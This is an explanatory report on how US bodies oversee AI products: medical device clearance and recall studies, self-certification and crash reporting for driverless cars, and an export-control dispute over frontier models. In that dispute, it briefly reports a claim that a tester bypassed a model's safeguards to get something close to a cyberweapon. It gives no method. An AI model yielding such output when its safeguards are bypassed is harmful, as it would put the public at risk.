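# Who oversees AI products in the United States, and whether that oversight prevents harm

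## What oversight of an AI product means, and which US bodies have some of it

The United States has no general regulator for artificial intelligence. No federal statute covers AI as a whole, no agency licenses AI products as such, and no public body is responsible for supervising the ethics of the companies that make them. Instead, federal agencies, state officials and courts use older powers over particular industries and kinds of wrongdoing, and apply them to AI where they fit. Some of these powers are strong. For example, a company generally needs federal clearance before it can sell software for reading medical scans, though it needs no permission to release a general-purpose chatbot nationwide.

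The fullest official survey of this arrangement is the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It reports that lawmakers had introduced hundreds of bills mentioning AI since 2017, but fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025, nearly half of them as provisions in spending or defense bills. The most expansive, a 2020 act, set up offices, research institutes and advisory committees. None gave an agency broad authority over how companies develop or use AI. *The Evolving Federal Landscape on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review by the law firm Brooks Pierce, found that this was still true in June 2026. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that Congress was unlikely to act before the November elections, and no law granting that authority had passed by early December.

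GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review by the auditors who work for Congress, counted 94 government-wide AI requirements and ten executive-branch groups with an oversight or advisory role. These concern how the government itself buys AI, keeps inventories of its uses of it, trains staff and funds research. They place no obligations on a company that sells an AI tutor to parents.

A *developer* builds an AI model or system, and a *deployer* uses one on customers, workers or the public. OpenAI is both when it runs ChatGPT on its own models. The two are often different firms, and existing law tends to apply to the deployer first, because it is the one that turned away the job applicant or watched the shopper. In December 2023, for example, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, brought an action against the drugstore chain Rite Aid for its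 use of facial recognition to surveil customers. According to the Congressional Research Service, Rite Aid agreed to a court-ordered settlement that bars it from using the technology for five years.

That was *oversight after harm*, which means investigation, recall, penalty or lawsuit once a product is in use. *Oversight before release* is the power to test, approve, attach conditions to or block a product before it reaches people. Either kind can rest on a *binding rule*, a legal duty that an agency, a state attorney general or a court can enforce, or on a *voluntary commitment*, a promise a company has no legal duty to make. Most binding oversight of AI in the United States comes after harm. Federal testing of *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models, before release rests almost entirely on voluntary commitments.

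### Ethics and law

The law covers only part of what people mean when they ask who keeps AI companies ethical. It covers deception, unfair treatment of consumers, discrimination, defective products and, in some sectors, products that nobody has shown to be safe. A great deal of contested conduct falls outside that list, such as releasing a model that some of the company's own staff think it should have tested for longer, selling to a customer that a rival turned down on principle, or replacing a support department with software. An observer can reasonably find any of these wrong, but no US body has legal grounds to act unless the company lied about it, broke a contract or a specific statute, or caused an injury that the law recognizes.

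A company's claims about its product can expose it to FTC action. No general federal law requires a developer to make its chatbot politically neutral or especially accurate, but if the developer advertises those qualities, a false claim may be a deceptive practice, which the FTC can act against. On July 1, 2026, the commission proposed a policy statement on whether AI companies deceive consumers when they steer a system's behavior against reasonable expectations of objectivity and accuracy. National Law Review's *No Single AI Rulebook but Plenty of Investigators* (2026), which describes the proposal, advises companies to expect regulators to compare their public statements with what their engineers and internal tests showed. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) similarly protects investors by pursuing public companies that overstate their use of AI. A company that publishes detailed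 ethical promises therefore takes on legal risk that a competitor avoids by making none.

The government can also move the boundary without a new statute by changing what it enforces. The clearest case is discrimination law. Under the theory of *disparate impact*, an employer can be liable for a neutral-looking practice that screens out one group more than another, even if nobody intended it. This matters more for hiring software than for a human manager, because a program has no motive for a plaintiff to prove. In April 2023, officials of the FTC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Justice Department's civil rights division jointly declared that existing law applies to automated systems. The government began to retreat two years later. Banks (2026), in the *Stanford Law Review Online*, traces the retreat from an April 2025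 executive order, through the Justice Department's repeal of parts of its anti-discrimination rules that December, to two of the department's legal opinions in June 2026, one of them concerning the EEOC.

Whether the retreat is a loss depends partly on one's view of disparate-impact theory. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* summarizes the dispute. Supporters think the theory exposes hidden motives and removes what remains of past discrimination. Critics answer that decision-makers cannot always know in advance which policies will have unequal effects, and may resort to race-based decisions to avoid liability. Federal agencies are not the only enforcers, because workers can still sue under the main employment discrimination statute, which the Supreme Court read in 1971 to cover practices that are "fair in form" but discriminatory in operation.

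However, a worker has to suspect something was wrong before suing. Kim and Eisler (2026) argue in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* that this is the obstacle, rather than legal doctrine: "plaintiffs cannot challenge what they cannot see." An applicant whom a program ranked 400th out of 500 gets the same rejection email as other rejected applicants, with no mention of the ranking.

### Who holds which power

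Two law-firm commentaries are usable guides to enforcement: one from National Law Review and Morgan Lewis' *AI Enforcement Accelerates as Federal Policy Stalls and States Step In* (2026). Both are written for companies that might hire a lawyer, so the firms have some reason to overstate the risk of enforcement, but their account of who enforces which statute is conventional. The table adds the bodies that regulate particular products or write standards.

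| Body | What it can reach | Can it act before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Unfair or deceptive practices in most industries, including false claims about what an AI product does | No approval power. It investigates and sues, usually once a product is on sale |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Health software that counts as a medical device | Yes, for devices that need clearance or approval |
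| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | Vehicle safety, including defects in driving software | It writes standards, but makers certify their own vehicles. Its main lever is the recall |
| Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) | Discrimination in hiring and employment, with or without software | No |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and bank supervisors | Lending and other financial services | No approval of AI products. Supervisors can examine a bank that uses one |
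| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | What companies tell investors about their AI | No |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Nothing by compulsion. It publishes standards and guidance | Only by agreement with the developer |
| State attorneys general | Breaches of state consumer, privacy, civil rights and child safety law, and of state AI statutes | Rarely. They investigate and sue |
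| Courts | Whatever a plaintiff or prosecutor brings: injuries, defects, discrimination, broken contracts | Rarely, and only if somebody sues first |

State attorneys general deserve more weight than one row suggests. Morgan Lewis points out that state laws against unfair and deceptive practices often allow a penalty for each violation and do not require proof that any individual lost money. Such cases are also hard for companies to move into federal court. The Justice Department can prosecute fraud and computer crime involving AI, but it also runs a task force that challenges in court state AI laws that the administration considers unlawful. Congressional committees can demand documents and testimony, often faster than a court would, but they cannot order a product off the market.

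The federal government has no complete list of its own powers to regulate AI. In a 2020 memorandum, the White House budget office told agencies to identify the statutes that let them regulate AI and any obstacles to using them. The Congressional Research Service found that few agencies appear to have published a full answer.

Only the FDA's row has a plain yes in the last column. At least on paper, the federal government has disclaimed any comparable system for frontier models. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, called for a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Under the order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), nothing in the section on this framework authorizes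 "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that under such a design, a major developer may decline to take part, the criteria may cover too few models, or the review may be too short to find the danger. The Commerce Department's own testing center, CAISSI, is very small. In November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

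On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could access two of its frontier models, Mythos and Fable. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched the models off for everyone.

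The Commerce Department acted under export control law, which lets it inform a single company that it needs a license, with immediate effect and no public rule-making. Nobody had used the law this way before. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the legal footing was uncertain because Commerce had said in three advisory opinions that using software remotely is not an export, and because a bill then pending in Congress would have given it authority over remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive struck down. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) considers the authority plausible on its face, but argues that Congress must supply standards and a defined process if the government intends to switch models on and off.

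The administration and Anthropic also disputed the facts. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the administration's side. He said that a trusted partner had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards and obtain something close to a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that a tester had found a narrow workaround exposing a few minor software vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that the department lifted the controls at the end of June after Anthropic added safeguards.

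No federal body has a standing duty to examine frontier models against a published standard before release, but the executive branch can stop one. It has shown that it will use an emergency power over access when it sees a threat to national security. That power probably also puts pressure on developers to agree to voluntary arrangements. On June 26, while the restrictions on Anthropic were still largely in place, another developer released its new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request.

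### General-purpose models and sector rules

The government's use of export law, a strange tool for the job, reflects the fact that most US product regulation depends on what a product is for. Software counts as a medical device when its maker intends it to diagnose or treat patients. A driving system comes under vehicle safety law because it is part of a vehicle. A general-purpose model has no single use. The same model may discuss a rash, rank job applicants and look for security flaws in a bank's software, and each task falls to a different agency or to none.

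The Congressional Research Service sorts possible approaches to AI regulation by what the rules apply to: the technology itself, a type of decision in any industry, or a single sector. President Biden's 2023 executive order applied to the technology. It required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold above any model then in use. (By May 2025 one model, xAI's Grok-3, had passed it.) The order did not require companies to obtain approval, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill that Congress did not pass, applied to a type of decision. It would have required large companies to assess the effects of automated systems on important decisions about consumers. Medical device law applies to a single sector. Because the first two approaches have been blocked or repealed at the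 federal level, federal oversight before release comes mostly from sector rules. General laws against deception and discrimination cover some of the remaining cases after release. Several states have passed statutes that go further.

The FDA regulates only some health-related AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), so an office scheduling program and a consumer chatbot that answers medical questions can both fall outside its oversight. A device that the FDA does regulate may be built on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that often belongs to another company. If the model's developer updates it, a cleared device may behave differently even though the device's maker changed nothing. In August 2026 the FDA published a paper asking for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback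 on Regulatory Approach* (2026) summarizes the paper as saying that monitoring after sale may have to extend to the foundation model. However, the FDA's authority is mainly over the company that sells the device.

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, as Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports. A sensible argument for this is that no test before sale can cover everything a generative system might produce. But the change would make the FDA, the only agency with a firm yes in the table, somewhat more like the others.

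### How anyone could tell that oversight prevents harm

Prevented harm leaves no record, because when a company fixes a flaw in response to a reviewer's question, nobody is injured and there is no incident to report. Failures are easier to count, so a tally of known incidents will make almost any system of oversight look useless. The tally also misses the many injuries that never come to light, like the applicant's unexplained rejection. Four kinds of evidence are still usable, though each has a weakness.

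The most direct evidence of oversight is a product that somebody blocked or changed. The export-control episode qualifies, since the models went offline and came back with more safeguards. It shows that the government had power over them, but whether it prevented any harm depends on whose account of the flaw is right.

Compliance checks establish whether the people under a duty carry it out. The federal government's record with its own AI rules suggests that compliance can't be assumed. In December 2023, GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies on meeting AI requirements already in force, and by July 2025 it could list only four as implemented. Even if companies comply fully, a badly designed rule can leave people no safer.

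Comparing rates of harm comes closest to showing whether oversight prevents harm, but it is also the hardest method to use well. It requires a count of injuries and a measure of exposure, such as miles driven or patients scanned, for products with oversight and for similar products without it. Regulators usually concentrate on riskier products, so a comparison that ignores this difference can make oversight appear to cause injuries. A new duty to report incidents also distorts the count, because recorded harm can rise even while actual harm falls.

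The last kind of evidence is delay, the time between the first harm and an effective response. Delay matters most for oversight that acts after harm, because it can only protect people who haven't yet been harmed. When software reaches millions of users in a week, even a delay of a few months can let many more people be harmed.

Defenders of the present system can fairly reply that the threat of a lawsuit works in advance, because companies take care to avoid one. Morgan Lewis advises clients to audit their systems for bias, keep records of testing and match their public claims to what the product does, which makes deterrence believable. But this does not show how many clients take the advice, or whether a company with billions of dollars depending on a release date would change that date for fear of a penalty years away.

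Since no single measure settles the matter, a fair comparison between, say, a medical scanner and a White House pledge has to ask the same things of both:

1. *Who had power before release?* This means a named body with legal authority over the product, as distinct from one that could only ask.
2. *What could that body require?* Possible answers run from a form or a published policy through test results to a refusal of permission.
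3. *Who found the harm?* It may have been the regulator, the company, a journalist, an outside researcher, or the family of the person who was hurt.
4. *What changed afterwards?* A fine that leaves the product as it was counts for less than a recall, a redesign or a new rule that binds competitors too.

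## Medical AI: federal clearance before sale

The FDA has more power over AI products before release than any other US body, because it can block the sale of a medical device. The evidence it requires depends on the product's risk and on whether a similar product is already on sale. It has allowed nearly all AI medical devices onto the market because they were similar to an earlier device.

### How an AI device reaches the market

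The FDA has no separate approval process for AI. A company first works out whether its software counts as a medical device. If it does, its risk class largely decides what review it needs before sale. Most Class I devices (low risk) need none. Most Class II devices (moderate risk) need *clearance*, and Class III devices (high risk) generally need *approval*, which is much more demanding. According to the Congressional Research Service, AI devices have mostly fallen into Class II. Makers in every class must register with the FDA, run a quality system and report adverse events.

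Clearance usually comes through the *510(k)* route, named after a section of the device statute. The company picks a device already legally on the market, known as the predicate, and tries to show that its own is "substantially equivalent". According to Laurent (2026), *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Authorization Pathways*, the new device must have the same intended use as the predicate, and either the same technological characteristics or different ones that raise no new questions about safety or effectiveness. The company submits performance tests but does not have to try the device on patients, so a program that reads scans can be cleared based on tests on stored images.

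A new kind of device has no predicate. If its risk is low or moderate, the company can request a *De Novo* classification, which requires showing that the device is reasonably safe and effective in its own right. In April 2018 the FDA used this process to authorize IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic eye disease in adults without a physician looking at the image. A De Novo device can then serve as a predicate for many later 510(k) submissions, which receive a less thorough review.

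High-risk devices go through *premarket approval*. The company must submit data from clinical investigations, including adverse reactions and complications, and the FDA refers the first device of each kind to an outside advisory panel.

All three routes were designed for products that stay much the same after sale, and a significant change normally requires another submission. That suits a hip implant better than a program whose maker wants to retrain it every few months. In 2022 Congress therefore authorized the *predetermined change control plan*. The company describes in advance the changes it intends to make and how it will test each one, and the FDA reviews the plan along with the device. A maker could, for example, plan to retrain its scan reader on images from more hospitals and release the new version only if it passed the tests in the plan. Changes that follow the plan don't need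 a new submission, but other changes may. The FDA published its final guidance on these plans for AI devices in August 2025. Laurent cites research that found low adoption of the plans among devices authorized between 2023 and 2025.

Laurent also counted the entries on the FDA's public list of AI devices as of September 5, 2026. Of the 1,614 entries, 1,553 (96.2%) had come through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. The true total is probably higher because the FDA finds entries mainly by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries, according to the list's web page, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. Yearly totals rose from 6 in 2015 to 335 in 2025, with radiology far ahead of every other specialty, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*.

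### Recalls and missing clinical tests

Two studies have used recalls to assess how well this process works. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices, or 6.3%. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of these recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate earlier research had reported for 510(k) devices in general.

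The early recalls are less alarming than they look, because Lee and colleagues counted every pairing of a recall number with a device. A single fault could therefore count several times, and the average recalled device had three recalls. Counted by device, 96.6% had no recall in their first year, and 91.8% had none in their first five years.

The study's main finding was that devices with no reported *clinical validation*, meaning tests on real patients or their data, had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). The calculation adjusted for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty. Devices made by publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall. A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department was "not able to confirm" the study's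 numbers.

In June 2026, Ren, Zheng and colleagues published *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a second study that modeled how long devices lasted before a recall. It followed 903 devices authorized up to August 2024. Companies had recalled 43 of them, after a median of 458 days. The raw figures agree with Lee's. Of the devices whose public documents showed that no clinical study had been done, 7.8% had a recall, compared with 2.6% of those with a study and 7.2% of those whose documents were unclear.

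However, the link between missing information and recall weakened once Ren and colleagues adjusted for other features of the devices. Devices with missing information had an estimated 1.39 times the hazard of recall, but the 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, which includes 1, meaning no difference. Their model estimated a typical device's risk of recall within a year at 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, with widely overlapping intervals. The paper's summary presents the link with missing information more firmly than those intervals allow.

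Hardware stood out much more. Ren and colleagues found recalls for 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device, and for 2.1% of standalone software. An MRI scanner with an AI feature can be recalled for a mechanical fault unrelated to the AI. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this difference, which may explain part of their result, including the high odds for public companies if those companies make more of the large machines. The two studies also used mostly the same devices, so the second is more a reanalysis than an independent confirmation.

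Neither study can show whether clearance itself prevents harm, because every device in both samples had gone through FDA review, leaving no unreviewed products for comparison. The studies do suggest that more clinical testing before clearance would probably prevent some recalls, though perhaps fewer than the figure of 2.8 implies.

A recall is an imperfect measure of harm. It means that someone noticed a fault and the company acted, by withdrawing the product or only correcting it. It is often unclear who noticed. The FDA's adverse event database takes mandatory reports from manufacturers and voluntary ones from health professionals. Ren and colleagues searched it for each device, along with safety notices from 18 European countries, and found nothing in either source for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. Their search by product name may have missed some reports, but about half the recalls seem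 to have had no warning in public reports.

Among recalled devices with reports, the most common problem was how the device was used, such as a clinician not using the software as its maker expected. Tests on stored images would be unlikely to catch that kind of problem. Faults can also take a long time to fix. When Lee and colleagues finished collecting data, 108 of the 182 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

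### Weak evidence or slow review

The strongest criticism of 510(k) is that equivalence to an old device proves little about a new one. If the first device in a line had little evidence behind it, each later device can be cleared by comparison with the one before and still lack that evidence. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and the medical literature for every AI device on the market by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had a study that measured patient outcomes, such as deaths or hospital readmissions. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a November 2026 review of AI for analyzing plaque in the heart's arteries, adds that hospitals may not get comparable results from two cleared products that do the same job, because clearance compares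 each product with its predicate and not with its current rivals.

Some devices, however, hardly need a study of deaths. Software that sharpens an MRI image can do its job well without measurably affecting how long patients live. A lack of public evidence also doesn't prove that no evidence exists, because the FDA's published summaries leave out most of what a company may have submitted. But the possibility of unpublished evidence helps the agency more than it helps a hospital, which can't see the confidential files when choosing between two programs that read scans.

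The opposite complaint is that review keeps useful tools from patients. Harrison.ai, a maker of radiology software, petitioned the FDA in October 2025 to let eligible companies skip 510(k) for certain programs that detect, diagnose or flag suspected disease on scans. In exchange, companies would monitor the software's performance after sale and accept limits on its distribution. Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices* quotes the petition's description of the American pathway as "burdensome and ill-suited to the rapidly evolving nature of AI". The harm that worries the petitioners is as hard to count as the harm that review prevents. Recall databases don't include patients whose tumors went unnoticed because their hospital had no detection software.

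On April 1, 2026, the FDA denied a request to exempt radiology AI devices from review before sale. The agency cited variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale, according to *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* in Becker's Hospital Review. It also said that earlier clearances of similar devices did not remove the need for review. The matter may not be closed, since *CDRH New* (2026), the FDA's log of announcements from its device center, lists another Federal Register notice about the exemption on September 16.

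AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* counts at least 255 radiology AI devices cleared in 2025, which makes it hard to argue that the 510(k) route blocks these products from the market. The count doesn't show how long each company waited or how many decided not to enter the US market, so it doesn't rule out the weaker claim that the process causes delays.

Tinglong Dai, the senior researcher on the 2025 recall study, has proposed a way to address both complaints. In a news release from his university, quoted in Optometry Times (2025), he called on regulators either to require human studies first or to "give approvals that expire unless the evidence shows they actually work." Expiring clearance would let hospitals use a promising tool early and require its maker to prove afterwards that it works. It would work only if the FDA withdrew products whose makers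 never produced the evidence, including products that hospitals had come to depend on. People disagree about whether the agency has enough power to supervise devices after sale. Congress has ordered it to report on what new authority, if any, it would need to monitor AI devices in use.

### Software outside review

Much health software is exempt from these requirements. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a device, including software for hospital administration, keeping patient records, and encouraging a healthy lifestyle unrelated to treating disease. The law also excludes some *clinical decision support*, which is software that gives recommendations to health professionals. To qualify, the software must let the professional independently check the basis for its recommendation, on the reasoning that a doctor who can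 see why a program suggests a drug can catch the program's mistakes.

On January 6, 2026, the FDA revised two guidance documents so that more products fall outside its review. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that under the first, on clinical decision support, the agency will ease enforcement for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a professional. This makes the doctor's own checking more important, because a doctor who sees one recommendation has less to compare it with than one who sees several. The second, on wellness products, relaxes oversight of certain wearables that estimate measures such as blood glucose without piercing the skin. Akin Gump's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026) reports that on the same day the agency withdrew its guidance on international principles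 for the clinical evaluation of medical software.

Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that neither document mentions AI and that the agency issued both without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. Lawyers disagree about how large the changes are. Honigman's *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* acknowledges that companies gained some flexibility but says the documents are not a wholesale revision. Guidance is not legally binding, so a later commissioner could reverse it without going to Congress.

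General-purpose chatbots are outside FDA review because of their intended use. Their developers offer them for all sorts of tasks and avoid presenting them as a way to diagnose or treat disease. The exclusion for decision support is a separate matter, since it covers advice to professionals and not software that advises patients directly. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* warns companies that references to a disease in their marketing, or use in urgent medical decisions, can bring even low-risk software under the FDA. The same model could therefore go without review as a general assistant but need clearance when another company sells it as an adviser for heart patients.

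This gives developers a reason to keep medical claims out of their advertising, regardless of how people use their products. According to MedTech Dive, as of September 2026 no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, though consumer tools had multiplied. The closest known candidate is a patient-facing application from RecovryAI. In March 2026 the FDA gave it a breakthrough designation, which can speed up review but doesn't permit sale. A company that seeks clearance for a narrow clinical chatbot has to prove its case to the FDA, while people can ask the same medical questions of a general chatbot that no regulator has examined for medical use.

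### Chatbots as therapists

This boundary is hardest to maintain in mental health, because a sympathetic conversation can resemble treatment even if no one calls it that. On November 6, 2025, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) defines these as digital products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition, including products that increase access to mental health professionals. Venable's *The Mind, the Machine, and the Model Drift* (2025) reports that by then the agency had not authorized any that used generative AI.

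Committee members saw promise in such tools for patients with psychiatric conditions. They also worried about how easily people are swayed by what an AI system tells them, the difficulty of monitoring for suicidal thoughts, and the effects of long-term use, according to ICT&health's *FDA assesses AI-driven digital mental health devices* (2025). These risks build up over weeks of conversation, so a test that scores single answers could easily miss them.

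The committee could only advise, and its subject was narrow. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start that the meeting would not focus on broadly available generative AI tools. That left out the general chatbots that families have blamed in lawsuits for deaths, and much of the rest of the market. Becker's Behavioral Health's *FDA panel reviews AI tools for mental health use* notes that the FDA does not regulate most AI mental health tools.

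The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper covers generative devices more broadly and suggests testing them somewhat as medical schools and licensing boards test doctors. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes two stages. A device would first take standard tests of its clinical knowledge and safety behavior. Its maker would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, for example by running the device silently alongside clinicians or having it talk to actors who play patients. The amount of testing would depend on how independently the device acts and how badly a wrong answer could hurt someone.

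Lenz sees a gap at the start of this plan, because the paper does not discuss how to write requirements for a product whose answers vary. A maker normally writes down what its device must do and then tests whether it does. She also doubts that the FDA will readily accept more uncertainty before sale in return for monitoring afterwards, because it has endorsed that trade in earlier guidance but been reluctant to make it in practice. The FDA's refusal of the radiology petition, only four months before it published the paper, fits her account because the agency gave the limits of monitoring as one of its reasons.

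The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports grading devices by independence and consequence, but warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports doubts among legal experts about the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work, which matters because states, not the FDA, license doctors. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* leaves open whether the agency would need new powers from Congress. The paper changes no rules, so companies must still use the existing routes to sell a generative device.

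## Driverless cars: self-certification, crash reports and recalls

A company can put new driving software on American roads without any federal agency testing or approving it first. Most of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's (NHTSA) power applies after release, when it can demand crash data, investigate defects and compel a recall. Since 2021, companies have had to report crashes involving their driving software, so the public record of harm is fuller for cars than for most other AI products.

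### Makers certify their own cars

NHTSA writes federal safety standards for equipment such as brakes, mirrors and air bags. Under *self-certification*, makers themselves declare that their vehicles meet the standards, and NHTSA can check afterwards. None of the standards tests how well software drives, for example whether it stops for a red light.

Tesla's Cybercab, a robotaxi with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, on September 3, 2026. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), Tesla told the agency that it had certified the cars as meeting all applicable standards, and the agency opened an audit the same day. NHTSA is asking, among other things, how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that some standards don't apply to such a car. (A maker can also request an exemption from a standard, but NHTSA must agree to it.)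 Less than two weeks later, the agency ordered Tesla to prove its case under oath, according to Lambert's *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026) reports that Tesla hoped to deliver cars to customers by the end of the year. The FDA settles such questions before it clears a device, but NHTSA was asking them while the cars were already carrying passengers.

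Makers must also recall a car if a defect creates an unreasonable risk, even if the car meets every standard. This duty covers software more directly. NHTSA treats driving software as vehicle equipment, so the duty applies when the software drives badly. The agency usually opens a *preliminary evaluation* and, if the concern holds up, moves to an *engineering analysis*. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* describes the engineering analysis as a required step before the agency can seek a recall. Companies usually agree to a recall before NHTSA orders one. The remedy for software is often a remote update, so a recalled car may stay on the road.

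California requires permits that federal law does not. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial use. A company that wants to charge passengers for rides also needs a permit from the state's Public Utilities Commission. The DMV doesn't certify that the software drives well, but it can suspend a permit immediately if it considers the cars a danger to the public.

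### What companies must report

NHTSA issued its Standing General Order on crash reporting in June 2021. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025. It binds the manufacturers and operators listed in it and covers two kinds of technology. An *automated driving system*, such as Waymo's, does all the driving, at least in certain conditions. A *Level 2* driver-assistance system steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system despite its name.

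The company must report a crash on a public road if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end, whether or not the software was at fault. It can't wait until it has verified the facts. A news story or a lawsuit about the crash is enough to start the reporting period.

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
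| Death, hospital treatment, an air bag deploying, or a pedestrian or cyclist struck | Within five days | Within five days |
| A vehicle towed away, with none of the above | Within five days | No report |
| Only property damage, generally over $1,000 | By the 15th of the following month | No report |

A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully faces civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

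Reporting rules were stricter before the 2025 amendment, when the deadline for serious crashes was one day, according to Mondaq. Consumer Reports criticized the decision to stop collecting reports of Level 2 crashes that end only in a tow-away, arguing that regulators should be strengthening the program. The change reduces paperwork, and many of those crashes injure nobody. But a car too damaged to drive has often been in a fairly serious collision, and the software may have behaved the same way as in a fatal one.

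NHTSA publishes most of what it receives, but companies may ask it to withhold the software version, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for, and the written account of what happened. Outsiders need these details to judge whether the software failed. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (November 2026), Hill and Parkinson identified deaths in the federal filings but asked how much the public could learn from redacted records. A system can be engaged during a crash without having caused it.

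### The Cruise crash

On October 2, 2023, a human hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked but hit her. It stopped with her underneath, then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet, according to the American Association for Justice's *NHTSA, automated driving systems manufacturer Cruise agree to consent order* (2024). She survived with serious injuries. Cruise later said that its software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and had tried to pull the car over.

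At the time, the standing order required a report within one day and an update within ten. Cruise filed both, but neither mentioned the dragging, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter. The company disclosed it to NHTSA in an updated report the following month. Cruise maintained that it had done a reasonable review in good faith. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that employees had tried to show regulators the full video, but a poor internet connection interfered and the employees did not point out the dragging aloud.

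On October 24, 2023, the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the vehicles were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then halted driverless operations nationwide, and in November it recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, according to Newsday.

The federal penalty came almost a year after the crash, in a settlement that NHTSA announced on September 30, 2024. Cruise had to pay $1.5 million, submit a plan for improving its reporting and file regular reports on its operations. It also had to meet the agency every quarter, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Penalized Over Incomplete Reports on Robotaxi Crash*. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month.

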